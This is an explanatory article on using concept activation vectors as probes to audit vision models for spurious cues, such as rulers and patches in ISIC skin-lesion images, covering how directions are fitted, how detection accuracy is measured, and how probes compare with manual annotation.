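# Concept probes for auditing bias in vision models

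## What is a concept probe, and what does a bias audit ask of it?

A concept probe is a tool for detecting a visible feature in an image, such as a ruler or a band-aid. It uses the numbers that an image-recognition model computes while making a prediction. Researchers build a probe from two sets of example images, one with the feature and one without. To audit a model for bias, they use the probe to sort thousands of images by whether they contain a feature that should not affect the prediction, compare the model's mistakes on the two groups, and test whether the feature affects its predictions.

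Suppose a classifier labels close-up photographs of skin lesions "benign" or "malignant". In its training photographs, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions and rulers mostly beside malignant ones, though neither object is a sign of disease. A classifier that learned the rule "band-aid means benign" would score well on those photographs, but might later label a melanoma benign because the patient was wearing a band-aid.

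The example is simplified, but *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes both patterns in the 2019 image collection of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In the ISIC collection used in *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), about half of the 19,372 benign images contained coloured patches and none of the malignant ones did. A rule that called every patched lesion benign would be right for all of the nearly ten thousand patched images. But *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) reports modest correlations between the diagnosis and seven kinds of artifact, labelled by hand in 2,594 other ISIC images.

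The band-aid and the ruler are *cues*: visible properties whose effect on a model is under audit.

### From an image to a direction

A neural network processes an image in a series of steps called layers. The first layer computes numbers from the pixels, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The list of numbers at a given layer is the image's *representation* at that layer. Each number is an activation, and the unit that computes it is a neuron. A layer with *m* neurons represents an image *x* as a list **a**(*x*) of *m* numbers, which the remaining layers turn into a prediction.

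Many vision models produce a grid of numbers at each layer, with a width, a height and a number of channels, so researchers must first turn the grid into a list. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put every number in the list. Pahde and colleagues keep only the largest value in each channel. This discards position, so it suits an object like a ruler that may appear anywhere in the image.

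A list of *m* numbers is also a point in a space with *m* dimensions. Usually no single neuron responds to rulers and nothing else. Several neurons may carry the same concept, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Pahde and colleagues give these as reasons to look for a weighted combination of neurons instead. If adding a ruler to a photograph tends to raise some activations and lower others in a fairly constant pattern, that pattern is a direction in the space, and images with rulers lie further along it than images without. This is a working assumption, and a given model may have no layer that separates the two sets of images cleanly.

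Kim and colleagues named such a direction a *concept activation vector* (CAV), which is now the usual term. A *concept* here is a property that a person can name and that the analyst defines with a set of example images. It need not be one of the classes the model learned to predict. To find the CAV, the analyst compares the model's representations of images with and without the concept. The original method does this by training a linear classifier on those representations.

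The auditor *projects* an image onto a CAV **h** by multiplying each of the image's activations by the matching entry of **h** and adding up the products.

*s*(*x*) = **h** · **a**(*x*) = *h*₁*a*₁ + *h*₂*a*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*a*ₘ

If **h** has length one, the score *s* is how far the image's representation lies along the direction. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the ruler direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A photograph with representation (2, 0.5, 1) scores 1.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.2, while one with representation (0.5, 3, 0.5) scores 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7. The second photograph's large middle activation doesn't affect its score because the direction gives that neuron zero weight. With a threshold of 1.5, the CAV becomes a concept probe that flags the first photograph but not the second. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

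### Five questions that audits run together

"Is the model biased by rulers?" sounds like one question. It contains at least five, and they have different objects.

| Question | What the answer describes | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: is the cue in this image? | One image | None by itself |
| Correlation: does the cue go with a class label? | A dataset | Dataset bias |
| Readability: can a probe recover the cue from the representation? | A layer of a model | None by itself |
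| Reliance: does changing the cue change the prediction? | A model | Model reliance |
| Error gap: do errors differ between images with and without the cue? | A model on a particular dataset | Disparity in errors |

Whether a concept is present in a photograph is a fact that a person can check by looking. An auditor needs to know this for each image before counting anything else.

An auditor measures correlation by counting how often the cue appears with each class, and can do this before any model exists. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a cue and a class label that holds in the data but has no bearing on the task. Counting alone can't show that a correlation is spurious, because someone has to judge whether the cue is relevant to the task. Bissoto and colleagues point out that the skin around a lesion may hold legitimate context for a diagnosis, so an auditor who treats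 everything outside the lesion as noise may be discarding evidence.

A correlation in the data gives a model a possible shortcut, which it may or may not use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which the stars always appear in one pair of opposite corners and the moons in the other pair. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location fit the training images equally well, and testing on images from the same source doesn't show which rule the model learned.

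*Reliance* is the degree to which changing a cue, with all else fixed, changes the model's prediction. The most direct test is to edit the photograph. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment on ISIC images in which researchers trained a classifier on data where only benign images had coloured patches. They then pasted patches onto images that lacked them, painted out existing ones, and checked the effect on the predictions. Concept methods instead move the model's internal representation along the CAV and measure the effect on the class score.

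Probes are best suited to testing whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations, which auditors can easily mistake for evidence that the model relies on that concept. A probe can find rulers in a layer that preserves straight lines and tick marks, even if no later layer uses that information. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem, that the auditor's own images may contain the correlation under audit. If rulers in those images appear mostly with malignant lesions, a direction that tracks malignancy will look like a ruler detector. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) applies a similar distinction to the dataset before any model is trained, scoring each attribute separately for how detectable and how useful it is.

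An error gap affects patients, but it does not reveal its cause. If clinicians use a ruler mainly when a lesion is large or ambiguous, a classifier may do worse on ruler images because the lesions are harder to classify, even if the ruler has no effect. A model may also rely on a shortcut without producing an error gap. In the collection that Rieger and colleagues used, no malignant lesion had a patch beside it, so error rates on that collection could not have exposed a model that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, however heavily it relied on them.

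All five questions apply to very different cues. Some are *artifacts*, by-products of taking or storing the picture, such as a watermark, a ruler, or a slight shift in brightness between scanners. Others are social attributes, such as perceived gender or skin tone. One dataset can hold both. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses chest X-rays with the patient's sex as one attribute and whether they have a pacemaker as another. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) audits only social attributes, comparing how gender, age and ethnicity are distributed across subgroups of a face dataset.

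The definition of reliance is harder to apply to social cues than to artifacts. An editor can paste a ruler into a photograph without changing anything else. But changing a face's perceived gender alters the hair, jaw, make-up and much else at once, so it is no longer obvious what "all else fixed" means.

### Manual annotation, the standard alternative

Auditors can learn which images contain a cue without using a probe. The standard method is to have people check every image for every cue and record whether it is present. Combining these records with each image's class gives *group labels*, such as "benign with ruler" and "benign without ruler".

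In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked all 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 for ink marks, dark corners, hairs and rulers. Annotators traced each ink mark in an image editor and fitted a circle to the unshadowed part of each picture with dark corners. A segmentation network outlined the hairs and rulers, and people corrected the outlines where necessary. Three reviewers then checked the ink marks and two checked the dark corners, settling disagreements with senior investigators. Most audits don't need outlines, only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the concept.

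Even yes-or-no labels take a lot of work, because the number of judgements is the number of images times the number of cues. Labelling four artifacts in 25,331 images takes about 100,000 judgements before anyone checks them, and an auditor who thinks of a fifth cue must go through the collection again. With a probe, a person gathers examples once (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine for some concepts) and a computer scores the rest. However, the labels then depend on what one layer of one model encodes. People must still choose the examples and label a sample by hand to find out how often the probe is wrong. Human labels contain errors too, so neither method is a perfect standard for checking the other. Auditors can also combine the two methods. Pahde and colleagues rank images by their projection onto the CAV and have annotators inspect the top of the list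 first.

### The datasets

Research on concept probes often uses the same five image collections, which differ in who labeled them and whether the labels cover cues.

The version of **ImageNet** that most vision models train on has 1,000 object classes and about 1.28 million training images. Each image carries one class label, which several paid online workers confirmed by vote (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Backgrounds and incidental objects have no labels in this classification task.

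**CelebA** consists of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 true-or-false attributes such as "blond hair", "wearing hat" and "male". *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) used a professional labelling company to label the attributes. According to *Fairness GAN* (2018), the labellers were 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. The "male" label therefore records how a face looked to a labeller, so "perceived gender" is the more accurate term. Bias studies often use blond hair as the class and perceived gender as the cue.

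Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the **Waterbirds** dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They placed 95% of the waterbirds in the training set over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

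The running example comes from **ISIC**. Its 2019 edition contains dermoscopic images from several international centres. Clinicians take these images through a magnifying instrument held to the skin. The dataset comes with diagnosis labels, but labels for rulers or ink exist only where later researchers added them.

**CheXpert** contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a rule-based program to extract labels for 14 observations from the radiologists' reports, and had radiologists label small validation and test sets directly. In this dataset, pacemakers are a cue for an enlarged heart because they appear more often in X-rays of patients with that condition.

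### The metrics

*AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a probe scores a random image with the cue above a random image without it. Suppose two images with rulers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without rulers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ruler image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the images, so it doesn't require a threshold.

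The *F1 score* measures the quality of the probe's yes-or-no labels after the auditor sets a threshold. Suppose 10 of 100 images contain a ruler, and the probe flags 12 images, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that have the cue, is 8/12, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of ruler images that it flags, is 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73. Accuracy is a poor substitute for F1 when a cue is rare. Wegley and colleagues found ink marks in 621 of 25,331 images, so a probe that never flagged anything would be right 97.5% of the time but have a recall of zero. Precision also applies to human labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) measures it as the share of a database's positive labels that human evaluators confirm.

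*Worst-group accuracy* concerns the classifier under audit and not the probe. The auditor splits the test images into every combination of class and cue, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. Imagine 1,000 lesion images:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Benign, ruler | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Malignant, ruler | 250 | 240 | 96% |
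| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 89%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. Accuracy is low on benign lesions with a ruler and malignant lesions without one, the two groups a model would get wrong if it treated rulers as a sign of malignancy. The worst group is also the smallest, with 50 images, so a few wrong cue labels could change its accuracy by several points.

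## How is a concept direction learned, and how well does it detect a cue?

To build a ruler probe, an auditor has to estimate a direction and a threshold from example images. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to estimate the direction. Some train a classifier to separate images with the cue from images without it, and others compare the average representations of the two sets. These methods can give quite different directions from the same images, and the direction that detects a cue best is often not the one that describes how the cue changes the representation.

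### The procedure

1. Collect images that show the cue and images that do not, for instance 500 lesion photographs with a ruler and 500 without.
2. Run every image through a model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Pool the activations so that each image yields a single list of numbers.
4. Fit a direction to the two sets of lists.
5. Project labelled images onto the direction and choose a threshold.
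6. Score images that played no part in the earlier steps, and compare the result with human labels.

The two sets in step 1 should differ in the cue and in little else. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for computing CAVs, shows why on Waterbirds, where bird and background usually match. When the researchers drew examples at random, the directions meant to represent the background tracked the kind of bird. They then compared landbirds over water only with landbirds over land, and waterbirds over water only with waterbirds over land.

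In step 2, an auditor who only wants to know which images contain a ruler can use any model that represents rulers well. The model under audit is needed only for questions about that model, such as whether one of its layers encodes the cue. The layer to use depends on the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that colours and edges are usually easiest to find in early layers, and more abstract concepts, such as a band-aid, in layers nearer the output.

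Pooling depends on the model's design. Many recent vision models are *transformers*, which cut an image into small patches and compute a list of activations, called a *token*, for each patch. Many transformers also have a class token that summarises the whole image. An auditor can use the class token, average the patch tokens, or score the patches one by one.

For step 5, Zaigrajew and colleagues set the threshold with Youden's rule, which maximizes the share of cue images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. Another option is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 score on a separate set of labelled images.

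Step 6 matters because a linear classifier can fit its own examples perfectly without learning anything that applies to new images. A classifier with 768 weights and an offset can separate almost any 769 points, whatever their labels. An auditor could shuffle the labels on 384 photographs with rulers and 384 without, and still get a direction that separates the two labelled groups without error. The auditor would discover the problem only by testing the direction on new images.

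### Directions from a classifier

Each example *i* has a representation **a**ᵢ and a label *t*ᵢ, which is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear classifier computes **w** · **a** + *b* and predicts "present" when the result is positive. The weight vector **w** is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions, and the CAV is **w** scaled to length one.

The usual choice is a linear *support vector machine* (SVM). Training one means finding the **w** and *b* that minimise

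(1/*n*) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *t*ᵢ(**w** · **a**ᵢ + *b*)) + λ‖**w**‖

The first term is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary whose score has an absolute value of at least 1, and it grows steadily as an example moves the wrong way. The second term penalises long weight vectors, which favours a wide margin between the two sets because the strip between the scores −1 and +1 has width 2/‖**w**‖. λ sets how much weight a wide margin gets relative to avoiding mistakes.

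Logistic regression uses the same linear score but turns it into a probability:

P(*t* = +1 | **a**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **a** + *b*))

Training maximises the total log-probability of the correct labels, usually with a similar penalty on **w**. The penalty's strength affects the direction, so it needs tuning. For each concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues tried 20 strengths spanning six orders of magnitude. They kept the strength with the best AUC on held-out examples, then refitted the classifier on all the training examples.

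### Directions from averages

A simpler method skips the classifier. Let **μ**⁺ be the mean representation of the images with the concept and **μ**⁻ the mean of those without. The *difference of means* is

**h** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻

Pahde and colleagues arrive at their *Pattern-CAV* by turning the classifier's task around. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, while Pattern-CAV predicts each activation from the label:

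**h** = Cov(**a**, *t*) / Var(*t*)

Each entry in the concept direction is the slope of a regression line for one neuron. If the label is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", the slope is the neuron's average activation when the concept is present minus its average when the concept is absent.

*FastCAV* (2025) offers a quicker replacement for the SVM. It subtracts the mean of all the examples, **μ**, from the mean of the positive ones:

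**h** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**

These three formulas give the same direction. If a share *p* of the examples has the concept and the labels are 0 and 1, Var(*t*) is *p*(1 − *p*) and Cov(**a**, *t*) is *p*(1 − *p*)(**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻). Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves the difference of means. FastCAV subtracts the overall mean, *p***μ**⁺ + (1 − *p*)**μ**⁻, from **μ**⁺. The result is (1 − *p*)(**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻), which is half the difference of means when the classes are balanced. This factor changes only the vector's length, and analysts rescale CAVs to length one anyway.

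Zaigrajew and colleagues prove this for balanced classes, but the algebra holds for any *p* as long as **μ** is the mean of the same examples. In their experiments, the three directions had cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means identical. Listing all three in a comparison therefore counts the same method three times.

Speed is a weak reason to prefer the difference of means to an SVM when fitting a single probe. On Waterbirds, fitting an SVM took Zaigrajew and colleagues about half a second for one concept and 1.2 seconds for the other, while the difference of means took less than a hundredth of a second. The time saved matters more when fitting many probes, as in *FastCAV*, which tracks concepts across a network's layers and throughout its training.

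### Filter against pattern

A classifier's weight vector is a *filter direction*. A *pattern direction* is the direction in which the representation moves on average when the concept is present. A layer with two neurons is enough to show how they differ.

Let *t* be 1 if a photograph contains a ruler and 0 if it doesn't. Let *d* be something that varies between photographs but has nothing to do with rulers, such as brightness. Suppose the two activations are

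*x*₁ = *t* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

Both neurons respond to brightness, and only the first responds to rulers. Here are four photographs:

| Photograph | *t* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Filter score, *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Pattern score, *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, bright | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ruler, dark | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| No ruler, bright | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No ruler, dark | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

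The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first. Brightness cancels, so the score equals *t* and the AUC is 1. An SVM with the widest possible margin would give this direction.

The mean representation is (1, 0) with a ruler and (0, 0) without, so the pattern is (1, 0). The pattern is a worse detector because it gives the dark photograph with a ruler a score of −1 and the bright one without a ruler a score of 2. It ranks three of the four pairs of photographs with and without a ruler correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. But it correctly describes the ruler's effect, which is to raise the first activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The two directions are 45 degrees apart.

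The filter's second weight is −1 because it removes brightness. It does not mean that rulers suppress the second neuron, since rulers have no effect on it. An analyst who moved a representation along (1, −1) to imitate a ruler would lower *x*₂, which no real ruler does, and the change would affect any later layer that uses *x*₂.

Pahde and colleagues, who took the distinction from neuroimaging research, prove a more general version. They add independent noise with variance σ² to each neuron, on top of the variation that the neurons share. If the shared variation affects both neurons equally and has a total variance of 1, the best filter is proportional to (1, *w*₂), with

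*w*₂ = −½ / (σ² + ½)

With no independent noise, *w*₂ is −1, as in the ruler example. With σ² = ½ it is −½, and the filter is about 27 degrees from the pattern. As the independent noise grows, *w*₂ shrinks towards zero and the filter approaches the pattern. The proof relies on only the first neuron responding to the concept. Changing *w*₂ therefore changes how widely the scores spread around their averages, but not the average gap between the scores of images with and without the concept. A smaller spread improves both the logistic and the SVM objective.

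The scale of each neuron's activations also affects the learned direction. If one neuron's activations are multiplied by 1,000, the concept's effect on that neuron and the neuron's entry in the pattern both grow 1,000-fold, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks 1,000-fold. Putting all neurons on a common scale first reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that analysts commonly skip this step.

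The researchers tested the idea on real networks using concepts whose effect they knew. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset, and generated cartoon-like birds whose class depended on a single body part. For each dataset, they made pairs of images with and without the concept and took the difference between the two representations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the SVM's filter was. However, the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

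That result follows partly from how the experiments define the true direction, which is the shift that the concept causes. A difference of means estimates the average of that shift when the two example sets differ only in the concept. The experiments do show, however, that the gap between filter and pattern is large enough to matter in trained networks. When the researchers looked at the neurons with the largest entries in each direction for the timestamp, the pattern's neurons responded to the timestamp, while the filter's included some that responded to other things.

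Which direction to use depends on the task. Pahde and colleagues say that filters may be the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept. An auditor sorting 25,000 lesion photographs by whether they contain a ruler needs scores that separate the two groups, even if some of the filter's weights only cancel brightness. The auditor needs the pattern to learn which neurons a ruler affects, or what would happen to a prediction if a ruler appeared.

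The pattern also has a weakness, which is that it can pick up other features that correlate with rulers in the example set. The two-neuron example doesn't show this because it assumes that brightness is unrelated to rulers. If the photographs with rulers were instead brighter by 1 on average, the difference of means would be (2, 1), which is partly a direction for brightness. The filter (1, −1) would still recover *t* exactly.

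Cues often co-occur with other concepts. Among CelebA training images labeled "mustache", 99.96% are also labeled "male". For each CelebA concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the highest cosine similarity between its concept activation vector (CAV) and that of any other concept. With representations from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, the average was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.17 for the SVM. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of 35 degrees, so many of the difference-of-means directions are nearly the same as another concept's. A classifier can avoid this overlap only if its training examples include enough exceptions to separate the two concepts, such as women with short hair or landbirds over water.

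### How accurate are the probes?

SwordBench, published in May 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods on images. It mainly studies what happens when an analyst removes a concept from a representation, but it also measures detection. Zaigrajew and colleagues used three pretrained models, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text. Each model turns an image into 768 numbers at its final layer. For every concept, the researchers fitted directions to up to 500 positive and 500 negative examples. The concepts were 39 CelebA attributes and four artifacts in ISIC images (dark corners, hairs, gel bubbles and rulers).

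| Model | Direction | CelebA AUC | CelebA F1 | ISIC AUC | ISIC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | Linear SVM | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| CLIP | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP | Linear SVM | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| SigLIP | Difference of means | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

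The SVM scored higher than logistic regression in every column for every model, as expected from the two-neuron example, but never by more than 0.01. An AUC of 0.88 means the probe misorders about one pair in eight.

The ISIC figures are more reassuring than they look, because the correlations between artifacts and malignancy in the training set are reversed in the test set. Rulers appear in 81% of the malignant training images and 31% of the benign ones, but in 8% of the malignant test images and 86% of the benign ones. The correlations for the other three artifacts reverse in the same way. A direction that encoded malignancy instead of rulers would usually rank test images without rulers above those with them, giving an AUC well below 0.5.

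However, the ISIC average covers only common artifacts. Zaigrajew and colleagues left out every artifact with fewer than 500 training examples, including ink marks (120) and coloured patches (113). The average is also less precise than the one for CelebA, because it covers only four artifacts and some are much easier to detect than others. The margin of two standard errors around the SVM's average AUC is 0.09 or more on ISIC, compared with 0.03 on CelebA.

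#### Straight boundaries and curved ones

All these probes are based on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. To test this, Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained two nonlinear classifiers on the same examples: an SVM with a curved boundary, and TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of numbers. With DINOv2, both matched the linear SVM's average AUC to two decimal places, at 0.88 on CelebA and 0.91 on ISIC. They also matched its average on CelebA with CLIP and SigLIP. At the final layer of these models, a single direction therefore detects concepts about as well as the more flexible classifiers do.

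In concept-by-concept comparisons on CelebA, 3 of the 12 tests that paired a linear SVM or logistic regression with a nonlinear classifier found a statistically significant difference. Overall, the nonlinear classifiers did better slightly more often. None of the ISIC tests found a significant difference, but with only four artifacts, the smallest p-value this kind of test can produce is 0.125, so none of them could have reached the usual cut-off of 0.05.

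#### Other ways to compute a direction

SwordBench covers 16 methods. Several start from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites a representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The SAEs in this benchmark have 24,576 features, of which at most 64 are active for any image. An encoder matrix *W*ₑ turns the representation into features, and a decoder matrix *W*ᵈ turns features back into a representation. An analyst can fit a direction **w** in the feature space and convert it into a CAV with either matrix. The table gives average AUCs with DINOv2.

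| Method | How it computes the direction | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of medians | For each neuron, the median activation with the concept minus the median without | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AurA | For each neuron, 2 × (AUC of that neuron alone − 0.5), or zero if that is negative | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| PCA | The direction in which the examples vary most | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LAT | Pair each positive image with a negative one, scale each difference to length one, and take the direction in which the differences vary most | 0.56 | 0.63 |
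| SAE with logistic regression | Fit **w** to the SAE features, then compute *W*ᵈ**w** | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| S&PTopK | Keep the 16 most useful SAE features, refit, and add up their encoder rows with the new weights | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| SAS | Drop SAE features that are rarely active or that both sets share, take the difference of means, and decode it | 0.79 | 0.75 |

PCA does badly because it doesn't use the labels. In the ruler example it would return almost exactly (1, 1), the direction of brightness. LAT has a similar problem when the pairs are random, because two unrelated photographs differ in many ways that matter more than the concept.

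None of the SAE methods beat a plain SVM on the original 768 numbers. This may be partly because an SAE loses information. The one for DINOv2 accounts for only about 70% of the variance in ISIC representations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the SigLIP SAE accounts for 89%, and logistic regression on its features reached an AUC of only 0.83, against 0.89 on the original representation.

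### Why a good AUC can go with a weak F1

With DINOv2, the SVM's AUC is nearly the same on CelebA and ISIC (0.88 and 0.91), but its F1 scores differ much more (0.56 and 0.81). Most of this gap comes from how common the cues are. F1 depends on precision, which falls when images without the cue greatly outnumber images with it, while AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of images with the cue.

Imagine a probe that flags 80% of the images with a cue and 20% of the images without it. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, this probe has an AUC of 0.88. Its F1 score in a collection of 1,000 images depends on how many contain the cue:

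| Images with the cue | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The probe separates the two kinds of image equally well in every row, but in the third row, five out of six flagged images do not contain the cue.

The two datasets fall in different parts of this table. In the ISIC test set, each of the four artifacts appears in 38% to 70% of the images. In CelebA, 21 of the 39 attributes appear in less than a fifth of the test images. Hats appear in 4% and bald heads in 2%.

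A higher threshold can raise F1 somewhat. Zaigrajew and colleagues set theirs by Youden's rule on balanced examples, which gives equal weight to the error rates for images with and without the cue. That weighting works poorly when 95% of the images lack the cue. In the third row, raising the threshold until the probe flags only 4% of the images without the cue would lift F1 from 0.29 to about 0.42. But the probe would then miss more than half of the images that contain the cue, and no other threshold would give a noticeably higher F1.

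With an AUC of 0.88, the probe can rank images so that an auditor checks the likely ruler images first. But if rulers are rare, its yes-or-no labels are too unreliable to define the groups in an error comparison without some correction.

### How many examples does a probe need?

Zaigrajew and colleagues also refitted the directions with between 10 and 500 examples of each kind. On CelebA, the methods based on averages levelled off at around 300 examples. The classifiers were still improving at 500, both in AUC and in how distinct their directions were, and might have improved further with more.

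The difference makes sense because the two methods estimate different things. Averaging treats each neuron separately, and 300 images are enough to estimate each neuron's mean. A classifier has to estimate how the neurons vary together to find which activations cancel an unrelated property like brightness. With 768 neurons and 1,000 examples, it has little more than one image per weight.

Easier cues need fewer examples. For watermarks that the researchers overlaid on ImageNet photographs, methods based on averages settled after 50 to 100 examples, and soonest when each watermarked image was paired with its clean copy. The water background in Waterbirds is also easy to detect. The SVM detected it with an AUC of 0.94 or more on all three models, although the training set has only 56 waterbirds over land to contrast with those over water. A background fills most of the picture, unlike a ruler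 or a strand of hair.

A probe saves less manual annotation when the cue is rare, because someone must first find enough examples to fit it. To find 300 images with ink marks in ISIC 2019, a person would have to inspect roughly 12,000 images in random order, almost half of the total. Using artificial examples or examples from elsewhere avoids this search, but they may not look like the cue in the collection under audit.

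### Where in the image the signal lies

SwordBench reduces each image to a single list of numbers, which can obscure a small cue. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every image patch separately in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. In their main experiments, they computed linear directions in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. They tested the directions on three photograph collections, COCO, OpenSurfaces and Pascal, whose labels mark where each concept appears in the picture.

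Most patches that showed a concept did not score clearly higher for it than patches from images without it. For each OpenSurfaces concept, Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold that only 2% of patches from images without the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, on average only about 40% of the patches that showed the concept scored above this threshold. Yet most images with the concept had at least one patch above it. They call these few high-scoring patches *SuperActivators*.

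They therefore gave each image the score of its highest-scoring patch and compared this with other ways of scoring an image. The table shows F1 scores:

| How the image gets its score | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring patch | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Average over tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model whether the concept is present | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
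| A random token | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The gain over the best alternative is 0.14 on COCO, 0.06 on OpenSurfaces and 0.11 on Pascal. Every method in the table had its threshold tuned on labelled validation images, except the direct question, which needs none.

For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold was so high that only the top 5% to 10% of the patches showing the concept passed it. A lower threshold let in more of those patches, but also so many without the concept that F1 fell. The exact figure isn't critical, as a fixed cut-off at the top 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight image and text datasets. The exception was directions from sparse autoencoders, which performed about the same at any cut-off, perhaps because their training already leaves most features at zero.

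Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to *attention*, the operation by which a transformer updates each token using the others. They analyse a simplified case in which attention both reads and writes along the concept direction. If *s*ᵢ is the concept score of patch *i*, one layer changes it to

*s*ᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to e^(γ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) and add up to 1, and λ and γ are positive constants. A patch with a high score gives most of its weight to other patches with high scores, so it gains more than the rest.

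If one of 22 patches scores 2, another scores 1 and the other twenty score 0, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the scores after one layer are about 2.71, 1.29 and 0.07. The gap between the top two patches grows from 1 to 1.42, while the gap between the second patch and the rest grows from 1 to 1.22, so the strongest patches pull away fastest. Over many more layers the effect would reverse, because every high-scoring patch would give nearly all its weight to the same top patch and receive nearly the same increase, but real networks end well before that point. The researchers found attention components of the required kind for every concept in every model they studied, and disabling them narrowed the gaps more than disabling random ones did.

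None of the three photograph collections contains medical artifacts, but a ruler at the edge of a lesion photograph is the sort of small, local cue that averaging over the whole image would dilute. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* keeps the largest value in each channel, which also guards against dilution but differs from taking the highest patch score. The largest values in different channels can come from different parts of the image, so the resulting list may combine a straight edge in one corner with tick-like hairs in another. A patch score comes from one place, so a person can check that patch for a ruler.

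## How do probes compare with manual annotation on cost and label quality?

A probe can replace nearly all of the manual labelling when the cue is common and the collection is large, but it may save very little when the cue is rare and the collection is small. Label quality is harder to compare, because auditors judge probes against manual labels, and on some attributes annotators disagree with each other about half the time, as they would if they guessed at random.

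### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor wants to check 100,000 images for 40 cues, and a person needs five seconds to decide whether one image shows one cue.

| Task | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label every image for every cue | 4,000,000 | 5,556 |
| Label 1,000 examples per cue to fit the probes | 40,000 | 56 |
| Check the probes on 500 random images per cue | 20,000 | 28 |

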